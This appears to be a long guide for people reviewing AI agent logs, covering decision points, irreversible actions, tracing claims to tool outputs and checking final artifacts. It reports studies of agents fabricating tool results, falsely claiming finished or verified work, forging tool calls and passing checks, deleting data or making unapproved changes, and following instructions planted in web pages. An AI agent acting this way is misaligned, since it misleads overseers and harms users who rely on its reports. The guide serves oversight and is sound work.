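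The labels describe activities, so they can miss decisions made during those activities. Each output gets one main label, and no output in this run was labelled as choosing a method of statistical analysis, although the agent analysed many results. Pilditch and colleagues had the same model label every output five times, and it gave the same answer all five times for 82% of them. The labels are therefore fairly stable, but the model could be making the same error each time.

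Delegations are easier to use. Transect classifies each sub-agent by the instructions it received, which may differ from what it went on to do. This suits a reviewer checking handoffs, because the instructions show whether the orchestrator passed on the task correctly.

The case for reading the steps around compactions rests more on reasoning than on data. An agent that continues from a summary may have lost a constraint it was following, much as a sub-agent may never have received one. Yet memory errors are only 1.2% of the mistakes in Rahman and colleagues' data, and none involved an overly crude summary. Those runs averaged around 30 steps, so few would have needed much condensing. In the Transect case, after three of the eight compactions, a new phase began within three of the orchestrator's tool calls, and after one other, it began within ten. New phases began every four or five outputs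 on average anyway, so these counts are not evidence that compactions caused changes of approach.

Suh and colleagues built Atlas, a tool that arranges a run as a tree of the directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, with its reasons for each choice. The abandoned branches are useful because a final report may not mention them. All 12 researchers and engineers the team interviewed had trouble recovering what an agent had decided and why, and most spent at least an hour making sense of a run. In a later study, 14 people each reviewed one run with Atlas and one with a standard chat workspace. They reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and the work lighter. Those ratings don't measure whether the reviewers caught more bad decisions.

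### Plans that look sound and decisions that look routine

A reviewer can read a plan carefully and still miss an error in it, because the evidence contradicting the error may only appear in a later tool output. In 68 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the symptom appeared. In 36 of those runs, this evidence came after the error entered. In the other 32, it was already there, so a reader who knew the earlier log could have caught the error on the spot. The remaining 27 failed runs contained no such evidence.

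In about two thirds of the failed runs, nothing earlier in the log contradicted the bad decision. A reviewer can still catch some bad decisions because they are visibly unsupported. In 25 of the runs, the fault was a fabrication, such as a fact the agent had never looked up. A reviewer can check where a fact came from without knowing that it is false. For the rest, it helps to treat the plan as a set of claims and look ahead for the first tool output that tests each one. This adds a step or two of reading per decision but is probably better than judging the plan by how sensible it sounds.

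Decisions can also be hard to recognise without context. Sun and colleagues describe an agent that was comparing a new search method with a saved baseline on 24 problems. When its parallel processing failed with a permission error, it switched to running the problems one after another and reported the switch. But the replacement code used a single stream of random numbers for all the problems, where the baseline had a separate one for each, so the comparison was no longer like for like. The step looks like a sensible response to a technical fault, and a reviewer would have had to read the code to see that the experiment had changed.

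Sun and colleagues reran the task with a review procedure that prompts the agent to check for ambiguities before it carries out a plan, and to check its changes of approach and its conclusions before it reports. The agent found the problem, restored the separate random streams and repeated the comparison, and the new method still performed better. They tried five such tasks, each once with the procedure and once without, and in all five the agent disclosed the key problem only with the procedure. These five pairs of runs show that the procedure can work, but are too few to establish how often it does.

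A human reviewer can check at the same points. The first plan, the instructions to each sub-agent, the step after a failed command and the claim of completion are all easy to find without understanding the whole run. Reading a few steps around each can show what changed and whether the agent's reason for the change was sound. The stated reason may be incomplete, since Macar and colleagues found that a hint can affect a model's answer without the model mentioning it. Some decisions also have no marker. When the website agent's command printed nothing, there was no failed command, new plan or handoff to draw a reviewer to step 2.

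## Irreversible actions

The website agent's mistake was easy to miss, but anyone could have fixed it by moving the finished pages into the right folder. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, no later step can undo the mistake. That is a reason to read every irreversible action, even if it leaves less time for reading plans.

### What makes an action irreversible

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect or compensate for it afterwards. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the actor must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. Deleting a sent email from the server doesn't undo sending it, because the recipient may already have read it.

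Irreversibility is different from severity. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) measures an action by the loss that remains after all available recovery. For a purchase of value *v*, of which a fraction *r* can be recovered, that loss is *v*(1 − *r*). In the paper's simulation, *r* averages 0.75, so a $50,000 purchase leaves an expected loss of $12,500. A final payment of $20 is fully irreversible but loses only $20. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* also treats stakes and reversibility as separate factors.

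Whether an action was authorised is a separate question from whether it can be undone. In the renamed-account run, an administrator could have changed the name back in a minute, but the agent still had no right to change it. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested agents on a change that needed a board's approval. Khurdi calls making the change without approval "governance-irreversible", because resetting the record afterwards doesn't supply the missing approval. The harm is real, but to find it a reviewer needs to check the rules on who may do what, rather than whether a backup exists.

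Some changes can be undone, such as an agent's edits to a file under version control, however many it makes. An action that changes nothing can still be irreversible if it discloses information, as when an agent fetches a web page whose address contains a customer's data.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, R0 to R4. The examples come from their tests of git and of a small database.

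| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Viewing the changes that are ready for the next git commit |
| R1, restorable | Meets all three conditions for exact undoing | An ordinary git commit, which one further command reverses |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Creating a database table; deleting it again can leave an empty internal table behind |
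| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Unstaging a partly staged file in git; staging it again can pick up a different version |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or compensate for it | Updating a database row without saving the old values |

Strictly, only R4 actions are irreversible, but R3 actions are worth reading too because the recovery may never happen. An action's class also depends on the circumstances. When Waghmare and Sufi saved the old database values before an R4 update, they could reverse it. When they undid a commit made in the middle of a merge, git lost its record of the merge, so the commit was less reversible than its R1 label indicated.

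Their classifier assigns a class from the tool's name and arguments, using a registry of 536 tools, and treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4. It gave the expected class in all 738 test cases, which shows that the software follows its rules. But the expected answers came from those same rules, so the test can't show whether the rules are right.

In a review of the registry, one of the two authors rated 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, and only 75 ratings matched the registry's. The ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools in R0 and R4, but for only 17 of the 80 in between. The author agreed with only one of the registry's 31 "restorable" labels. Most of the ratings that differed were higher than the registry's, so a reviewer of agent logs should be wary of labels that mark an action as easy to undo.

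Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where requiring approval for calls classed R2 or above would have stopped the agent. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, 1,904 of 8,761 calls would have needed approval. A simpler rule that requires approval for every write would have stopped 1,895, so using the classes left about as many calls to review.

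The gate did better on runs where someone had planted malicious instructions. In 29 of these, the attack succeeded and the researchers could tie it to a particular action. The gate would have stopped that action in all 29 runs, and the simpler rule in 18. The gate stops 11 more because it treats web requests as possible leaks once the agent has read data; if it counts them as ordinary reading, it also stops 18.

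### The case for reading every one

The argument for opening every irreversible action in a run rests on four premises:

- There are few of them.
- A reviewer can pick them out of the log without reading the rest.
- They carry much of the possible loss.
- A reviewer can judge each one from the step itself.

All four hold for an agent that occasionally makes a payment through a dedicated payment tool, but each needs qualification for an agent that can use a command line and has a week to work.

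### How many there are

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public API, and used Anthropic's model Claude to classify them. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 200 calls would contain 1.6 irreversible actions on average, and reading them all would take minutes. If they were spread randomly across runs, about one run in five of that length would contain none.

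That average of 1.6 irreversible actions may not describe any particular long run. Anthropic sampled individual calls and couldn't link them into sessions, so it has no count per run. Nearly half the calls were software engineering, where agents mostly read and edit files. The average would also be 1.6 if nine runs in ten had no irreversible actions and the tenth had 16. Claude also had to judge whether each call was irreversible from its context, which may not show whether a deleted file had a backup.

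Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two benchmarks in which agents do customer service and office work. They found that 22% of tool calls had external effects, meaning that the calls paid, refunded, deleted, updated, sent or created something. Many of these effects can be reversed, so the share of irreversible actions is far below 22%, but an agent that issues refunds will still take more of them than one that fixes bugs. At 22%, a run of 200 calls would contain 44 that might be irreversible, several times what a reviewer with time for a dozen steps can read.

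Actions with external effects also tended to come late in a run. A reviewer who reads only the opening would see where many command-line errors begin but miss most of the actions through which those errors do harm.

### Finding them in the log

If an agent acts only through named tools, a reviewer can list the dangerous ones and search for them. Khurdi did this for two business systems and marked some tools as irreversible, including one that sends notifications. The method doesn't work when the agent can run arbitrary commands.

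*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52 of them, a filter failed because it checked a command's text and not its effect. An agent can delete a file with the usual command, a search tool that has a delete option, or a line of Python. And a routine install command can run a hidden script that does almost anything.

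Rahman and colleagues audited their runs for unsafe actions, including runs that had passed their tests. An AI judge read each candidate action in the context of the full run and flagged 65 as unsafe, 75% of them irreversible. A keyword scan would have missed 77% of the 65. The most common type was overwriting a file (19 cases), which is hard to search for because almost any command that writes to a file can also overwrite one. Another 17 actions deleted data, and 13 destroyed databases.

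The 77% should be treated with caution because Rahman and colleagues also used a keyword scan to pick candidates for the judge. That scan presumably used a much broader list. If so, the audit would have missed any unsafe action that contained none of the listed words, and the true number of unsafe actions would be higher than 65.

The agent's own account is a poor guide to where the damage is. In 68% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. Khurdi found the same behaviour in one family of models, and grading based on the transcript scored those runs as safe refusals.

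Comparing the system before and after the run avoids most of these problems. Khurdi's benchmark does this with a copy of the database, so it finds damage regardless of which command caused it or what the agent wrote about it. For files, a reviewer can list everything the run deleted or overwrote, then find the steps responsible. The comparison doesn't show emails, payments or leaked passwords, so the reviewer also needs a record of what left the system.

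### How much of the loss they carry

*POLAR* (2026), which proposes a check on agents' tool calls, argues that one irreversible mistake can undo hours of correct work. That is plausible, but there is little evidence on how much of the total loss comes from such mistakes.

Among the reports Zhong and colleagues studied in which the outcome was known, the harm was unrecoverable in 40%, took substantial effort to repair (for example, from backups) in 29%, and was easy to repair in 31%. These percentages don't measure how much money or work was lost, and people are probably more likely to report a disaster than a file they restored in a minute. Still, a search limited to unrecoverable harm would miss many cases that took substantial effort to repair.

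Irreversible actions don't all deserve the same attention. An agent that emails customers all day takes hundreds of them, nearly all trivial. Based on Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's formula, reviewers could start with the actions that have the largest remaining loss, which means estimating what is at stake and how much of it somebody could recover. A large purchase with a partial refund may then come before a small payment with no refund.

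### The deleted experiment

One of Rahman and colleagues' runs shows how hard it can be to judge an action from the step alone. An agent was building a software project when the system reported that the disk was full. The agent cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and weeks of computation were lost. It then finished the build, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

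Suppose an agent runs out of disk space during a build and deletes a large directory that holds the only copy of an experiment. Each step looks reasonable, since the build needs space and removing one large directory is quicker than removing many small ones. A reviewer who opened the deletion would see a sensible response to a real error message. The same command would have done little harm if the experiment had been backed up, but the lack of a backup may not appear anywhere in the log.

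Still, a reviewer can object to the deletion without knowing about the experiment. The agent chose the directory by its size, which is no evidence that its contents were disposable, and the task didn't require deleting files that the agent hadn't created. For any deletion, a reviewer can ask who made the files, whether the task called for removing them, and what the agent checked first. The judge in the audit found that all 65 unsafe actions were unnecessary for the task and that the agent had acknowledged no risk in 97% of them.

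A reviewer who checks only whether a step helped the task will miss many of these actions. In the existing step labels, 54% of the unsafe actions are marked correct. Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error only if it leads away from a solution, and freeing disk space led towards one. By their two judges' counts, between 3 and 14 of the roughly 1,150 solved runs (about 1% at most) contained an irreversible, destructive action. Checking the result would not have exposed any of them.

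### Judging an action with its history

The evidence may also lie in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. Only someone who knows how the agent built the file can tell that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

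They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse such requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instruction and the full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
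| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from seeing more information. Linking the steps may have helped further, but the interval around the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. With the best display, volunteers still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the problem ran through several intermediate steps, linking them didn't help, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fullest displays.

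For a spot-check, this means budgeting for more than one step per irreversible action. The reviewer should read the task's restrictions, then trace whatever the agent sent or deleted back to where it came from. Hossain and colleagues automate part of this by recording the ancestry of each file. When an agent writes a file *z′* from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the recorded ancestry L satisfies

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ),

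so the new file inherits every source of its inputs. The rule is deliberately cautious. A file of totals also has the raw invoices in its ancestry, and somebody still has to check whether the rows themselves are in it.

Some harm doesn't show up in any single agent's log. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated fifty purchasing agents that reacted to the same price alert. Each agent had a good reason to buy and stayed within its own limit, but together their purchases exceeded the company's risk limit in all 300 simulated runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average.

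### What review can do afterwards

A reviewer who reads about an irreversible action the next morning can still limit what follows. The company can change a leaked password before someone uses it, or warn a customer about a wrong email. Speed matters more when the harm can still be repaired, because people keep working from the changed state. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring an old copy always erased any later edits by a colleague. Merging the changes saved those edits when they were in a different paragraph. A reviewer should therefore check what has happened to the file since the agent's action before undoing anything.

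A review can also prompt someone to set up backups, but a clean log from one run is weak evidence that the agent is safe. Khurdi ran nine models repeatedly on the same tasks and found no task on which a model did damage every time. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, made the unapproved change in 5 of 32 attempts. At that rate, a reviewer would need to check 14 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing the damage at least once.

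### When approval has to come first

If a loss would be unacceptable and nobody could repair it, the check has to happen before the action. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that agents should never take R4 actions on their own and should ask before every R3 action. Agents might not make up for a missing check by being more careful. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on scenarios cut off just before a risky action. When they edited the scenarios so that nobody would review the action before it took effect, 52.3% of the responses that had been safe in the original versions became unsafe.

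People stop reading approval requests when they get too many, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Hyrax reports stronger evidence from a test with dangerous commands, in which people caught only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Users reject the agent's plans 39% of the time, so they seem to read plans more carefully than individual requests, though plans may also deserve rejection more often.

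A gate that requires approval for every write would soon reach that point. At the rate in Waghmare and Sufi's replay, a run of 200 calls would produce about 43 requests. At Anthropic's rate of 0.8%, it would produce one or two, few enough for a person to review properly. Approval therefore works best when limited to a short list of actions, and each request should include the history that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers needed.

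One way to shorten the list is to make more actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. Reading a secret or sending data out still needs approval beforehand, because a file system can't undo either one.

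Another option is to make the agent give evidence before it acts. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests how agents respond when users falsely accuse them of mistakes. The agents often undo correct work. A gate that blocked deletions and reversals until the agent cited evidence, or the user confirmed again, cut this over-correction by about 72%. Instructing the agent to find evidence first cut it by about 69%, so most of the benefit may not require a gate. But an agent can ignore an instruction more easily than a gate, and a gate also leaves a record of the evidence for the reviewer.

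### Serious errors that leave nothing to undo

Most failed runs would pass a review of their irreversible actions. In Rahman and colleagues' collection, 1,367 runs failed, but the audit flagged only 65 unsafe actions across all runs, including the solved ones. At least 95% of the failed runs therefore contained no flagged action.

Many of the worst decisions described earlier belong in this group. The research agent that chose a bad scoring threshold could have rerun its experiments with a better one. A manager agent that garbles the user's question harms nothing outside the run, and an agent that fabricates a result may only write a few numbers to a file. These errors are easy to correct until somebody relies on the result. A company may then launch a product or a doctor may change a treatment, and that irreversible action won't be in the agent's log.

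## Tool outputs and the claims agents make from them

By comparing an agent's report with its tool outputs, a reviewer can catch a fabricated number before anyone relies on it. The tool outputs are usually stronger evidence than the agent's account of them because the harness records them, while a language model writes the account and can write "all 40 tests pass" even if no tests ran.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) re-scored 33,583 runs by 13 agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, agents reported tool results although no tool had run. This happened largely because models wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same response, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. A reviewer therefore has to look for the tool's output, since the call alone doesn't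 show that the tool ran.

People also miss claims that have no tool output behind them. Three annotators labelled 100 of the runs by comparing each answer with a short description of the task. By majority vote, they accepted eight runs in which the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

### Evidence that agents left unused

In 68 of 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found evidence that contradicted the error before the symptom appeared. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of the 68. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued as before. In the remaining run, presumably no agent saw it.

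A reviewer could find some of the 19 by searching the agents' messages for words of doubt. To find any of the 41, the reviewer has to read the tool outputs, because nothing the agents wrote points to the evidence.

The study covers only failed runs, so 7 out of 68 does not measure how often agents use contradicting evidence across all runs. The AI annotator also knew that each run had failed, which makes a contradiction easier to recognise.

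Still, experiments have found agents ignoring useful evidence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a test that put the decisive passage directly into a search agent's context. An agent built on the model Nemotron kept searching until its 20-round limit in 19 of 51 episodes. In a separate test with the same questions and passages, it answered correctly 89% of the time, so it was able to use such passages. An agent built on Qwen3.5 did much better, answering correctly in 44 of 50 episodes.

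*RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents control robots, reports a similar problem with images. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes and Codex in 70.9%. In a later analysis of 23 tasks, a fresh judge could detect 70.2% of Claude Code's failures from the final camera frames. When the agent was told whenever an individual action failed, it still claimed completion in 81.2% of failed episodes, down from 87.5%.

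### Fabrication and misreading

Wang and colleagues found that 25 of the failures (26%) were fabrications, including lookups and checks that an agent claimed but never carried out. Another 10 (11%) began when an agent misread or dropped an observation in its input. A reviewer can expose a fabrication by searching for its source and finding none, but to catch a misreading, the reviewer has to compare the agent's claim closely with its source.

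Fabrication started 39% of the failures in the system where a manager agent assembles a team of experts, but only 7% in Magentic-One. Most of the other failures in the study began with a wrong decision or a garbled handoff. Tracing claims is less likely to expose these failures, because every factual claim in such a run may be true.

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan et al., 2026) measured fabrication across whole runs of six research agents, which search the web and write a report, on 100 questions. Software split each run into single claims and compared each claim with the retrieved pages. Between 10% and 15% of claims, depending on the agent, had no support anywhere in the run. Another 7% to 21% cited a page that didn't support them, although a different retrieved page did. These rates would probably be lower on ordinary questions, because most of the 100 were selected after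 two other agents had hallucinated heavily on them.

In the Gemini and OpenAI agents studied, more than 57% of the errors that later errors built on came in the first third of the run. In Salesforce's agent, over 40% of errors came in the last third. A reviewer of research reports should therefore trace some claims back to the earliest searches, but can't assume later searches are sound.

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes 443 runs in which people marked the step responsible for a wrong answer, and 250 runs without hallucinations. The best of 13 models found the marked step 41.1% of the time. The five proprietary models averaged 11.6% on errors in tool use. The four kinds of tool-use error include missing calls and wrong arguments, which may not produce an error message. The models date from 2025, and the test was harder than a typical set of logs because the researchers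 removed runs on which four AI judges fully agreed.

### False claims of finished work

Claims about what the agent did are easier to check than claims about the world, because the log should record what the agent did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit, and compared each report with the files that had appeared in tool outputs. They counted a file as covered if the agent saw at least one line unique to it.

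Even by that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. The agent explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, didn't disclose the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers designed the tasks to bring out this behaviour, so the rates don't apply to all agent work.

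In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' claims of completion with the final database state in simulated customer service tasks. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and about the same share of failed retail tasks, but only 3% of failed telecom tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer could also check the system, which may explain the difference, though Advani tested only one such setting.

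Advani also studied 1,879 failed runs in AppWorld's everyday apps and found that agents had recorded success in 75.8% of them. The runs used older models in two agent designs. Typically, the agent had read from the apps repeatedly, changed nothing, and then declared the task complete. A reviewer can catch this by looking for a call that could have made the claimed change, without judging the quality of the work.

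### How to trace a claim

Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a review that starts from a reported claim and works backward to the file, action and check behind it. A reviewer can do the same by hand:

1. Choose a claim from the final report that somebody would act on. If it contains several facts, take one.
2. Before opening the log, write down what tool output would have to exist if the claim were properly supported. This makes it harder to accept whatever looks vaguely relevant.
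3. Search backward for that output. If the cited source doesn't support the claim, search the other outputs before calling it a fabrication.
4. Compare the names, numbers, units and dates, and read the arguments of the call that produced the output.
5. Check whether a later step contradicted the output or changed the thing it describes.
6. If no output supports the claim, record that as a finding.

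The last step is easy to skip, because a reviewer who finds nothing may assume that the source is somewhere else. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) applies a strict version to automated reviewers, rejecting any of their claims that don't name the supporting place in the log. It also has a category for required actions that the agent never took. A claim without a source may still be true, since the model may have known the fact from training, but somebody should check it before relying on it.

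The output to look for depends on the claim:

| Claim in the report | Output to look for | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| "I reviewed every file" | The contents of each file | Some files never appear, or only a few lines do |
| "I updated the booking" | A call that changes the booking, and its result | The agent only read the booking |
| "All the tests pass" | A test run after the last edit | The run came before the edit |
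| "The archive holds 20 records" | A search result that gives the total | The tool never returns more than 20 |

In one of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents reported a set of gyms as verified. They had to check each gym's distance, so a reviewer would expect to find a map service or web page that returned those distances. Working backward from the claim, the reviewer instead finds the verifying agent's note that the distances were "simulated", meaning that no agent looked them up. The distances therefore have no source, and the claim that the gyms were verified is false even if they happen to be close enough. The reviewer can then look up one of the distances to see how much it matters that they were invented.

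A reader who checked only the verifier's conclusion would have missed this. In other runs, agents passed a placeholder such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool, and the tool reported success. Step 4 includes the arguments because only they show that no real lookup could have taken place.

Tracing a final answer to its source can also show that no agent produced it. In 25 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the collection that Wang and colleagues used, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the harness then printed such an answer. In 21 of those 25 runs, human annotators had blamed the failure on an agent other than the orchestrator.

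### When the tool output misleads

A tool's output can support an agent's claim and still be wrong or incomplete. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive. When somebody asked for records from 1920, its search tool returned "Found 20 document(s)". The archive held 4,772 matching documents, but the tool fetched at most 20 and its output didn't show the limit. Another tool returned "Searched the FULL text" after reading only the first million characters.

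Jeffries tested how much this wording matters. Three AI verifiers each judged 30 false answers against the original outputs and accepted the answers in all 90 judgments. When the outputs stated the missing limits or uncertainty, the verifiers rejected the same answers every time. In a separate test, Jeffries varied both the question and the evidence for 46 false answers that agents had written, and two verifiers judged each one.

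| Question to the verifier | Accepted with the tool output only | Accepted with the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

A reviewer who follows the tracing procedure but has only the output would make the same mistake as the verifiers. The reviewer should check the tool's limits in its documentation or code before relying on a count or on a search that found nothing. The examples come from a single system, but a round number of results that matches a common page limit is a warning sign in any system.

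A faulty tool may also return a plausible wrong value. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models through 1,920 trials, some with faults injected into their tools. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a wrong value in the right format, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so the 58.8% figure overstates how well they detected wrong values. Telling them to check each result didn't help.

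Searching a log for error messages mostly finds faults that agents already notice. To catch a wrong value that came with no error message, the reviewer needs a second source. The easiest is often to repeat the call, if it only reads data.

Sometimes the output is accurate but answers a different question. Gurram changed one argument in an agent's first tool call, for example from London to Manchester in a weather request, and let the agent continue with the result. The Manchester report was accurate, so the error was visible only by comparing the report with the user's question. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. AI judges that compared the answers with a task description put the increase at only 2.5 percentage points.

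An output can also go out of date during a run, as when the agent reads a file, changes it, and later reports the old contents. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) proposes recording the exact passage behind each claim, the version of the source, and the steps that led to the claim. Without such a record, a reviewer can look for later edits to the file or reload a web page. Checking a second kind of evidence also helps. In *StructAgent* (2026), automated checks of files and apps found evidence that screenshots missed, and screenshots revealed cases where those checks had matched something outdated.

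Websites may also present true information in a misleading way. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated shops that could promote some products and delay showing their full cost. Agents bought the best product for the user in 78.6% of episodes without these tactics and 17.3% with them. It identified 23 cases where the agent found the best product but ruled it out after misreading, forgetting or misjudging a decisive fact, most often by confusing the list price with the full price. When checking a purchase, a reviewer should look at the checkout page as well as the search results.

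A web page or email can contain planted instructions for the agent. An accurate log of that text is not evidence that the user wanted the agent to obey it. If an action follows from text in a tool output and nothing in the task calls for it, the reviewer should treat the action as suspect, even if it closely matches the text.

When an agent writes its own tests, a passing result shows only that the code met those tests. If the agent misunderstood the task, it may have written the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests. Even independent tests can miss errors. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a program that earned a benchmark's reward while violating the acceptance condition stated in the task. The verifier kept a counterexample that anyone could run. A reviewer with little time can read what the tests check and try one case directly from the task.

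In rare cases, the agent has forged the record. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident analysed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A log that the harness stores where the agent can't access it protects against this better than careful reading does.

### What tracing costs and what it misses

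Checking every claim is impractical. Two people who audited 20 research runs for Zhan and colleagues had to judge about 8,800 claims, actions and parts of questions, or 440 per run. At one minute per item, each run would take each person more than seven hours. Wang and colleagues dropped seven logs of over 200,000 characters as too long for a person or a model to read in one pass.

Tracing only a few claims takes much less work than tracing all of them. If 10% of a report's claims are fabricated, ten claims chosen at random will include at least one fabrication about 65% of the time. Choosing claims that the conclusion depends on won't necessarily raise that chance, but any errors found among them will matter more.

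Software can shorten the search. LEDGER links claims to the actions and files behind them and lets the reviewer open the original records. An AI model creates those links, so a missing link may be the tool's error and not the agent's. Kim and colleagues, who built LEDGER, demonstrate it on a data analysis and a coding task but don't measure whether it helps reviewers catch more errors.

Some comparisons, such as the file counts by Smyth and colleagues, need no AI judgment, but they can overstate what an agent did. Among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines.

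The larger weakness of selecting by claim is that it misses whatever the agent left out. In 213 of the 774 incomplete reviews, the agent neither claimed a full review nor disclosed the gap. These agents missed 42% of the planted defects. A reviewer could find a source for every sentence in such a report and never learn about the unread files. In the largest shops built by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on the first of 88 result pages in all 50 failed episodes. Everything it reported about the products it had compared could still have been true.

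To find omissions, the reviewer has to start from the task. In one *StructAgent* example, an agent had to fill in 21 conference locations and declared the job finished after 8. Counting the required cells exposed the gap, although the 8 answers might all have had good sources. For a file review, the reviewer can list the files named in the task and search the outputs for each one.

Open-ended research has no such list, so the reviewer also has to open some outputs that the report never cites. Zhan and colleagues found that their agents used much less of what they retrieved late in a run, even when it was more relevant. Among similarly relevant material, the agents ignored 84% of the small clusters of related passages and 74% of the large ones. These results suggest looking for missing facts in pages that the agent found late and that differ from the rest.

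## Final artifacts: what the end product shows and hides

Comparing the final artifact with the task is the quickest way to find out what an agent left undone. But parts of the artifact can be inconsistent. In an example from Advani, an airline agent tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either.

The *closing message* is what the agent tells the user at the end. The *delivered product* is what the user asked for, such as a patch, a report or an answer. The *end state* is how the run left the files, databases and accounts the agent could reach. For a refund, the end state is the product, and the message only describes it. For a code fix, the product is the patch, and the end state also includes anything the agent deleted or installed.

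When these disagree, the reviewer should normally trust the end state. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) ranks the evidence for reviewers of web agents. The state of the website comes first, followed by screenshots, the results of the agent's actions and its final answer. The agent's notes come last and never override the rest.

### Why start with the artifact

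A final artifact is usually much shorter than the run that produced it. The human-written fixes in METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) change about 17 lines on average. Rahman and colleagues found that agents take an average of 28 steps on tasks of this kind. A single step can print more than 17 lines.

The artifact is also what users receive, and it excludes errors the agent fixed. Software engineering agents usually solve the task despite a mistake, so a reviewer who reads from the first step will stop at many mistakes that no longer matter.

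Reading the last few steps of the log can't replace checking the artifact. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the final step is labeled "correct". This is partly because the paper defines the many failures without a first mistake as having no wrong steps, so their final steps can't be labeled wrong. But roughly 70% of the failed runs that do contain a wrong step also end on a correct one. A failed run can end this way because submitting a finished patch is reasonable if the agent believes the patch works.

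Some agents submitted placeholder or mock solutions, or forged a passing check, mostly on open-ended tasks that had no automatic test. A reviewer can recognise a placeholder by opening the code, but probably not by reading only the agent's closing message.

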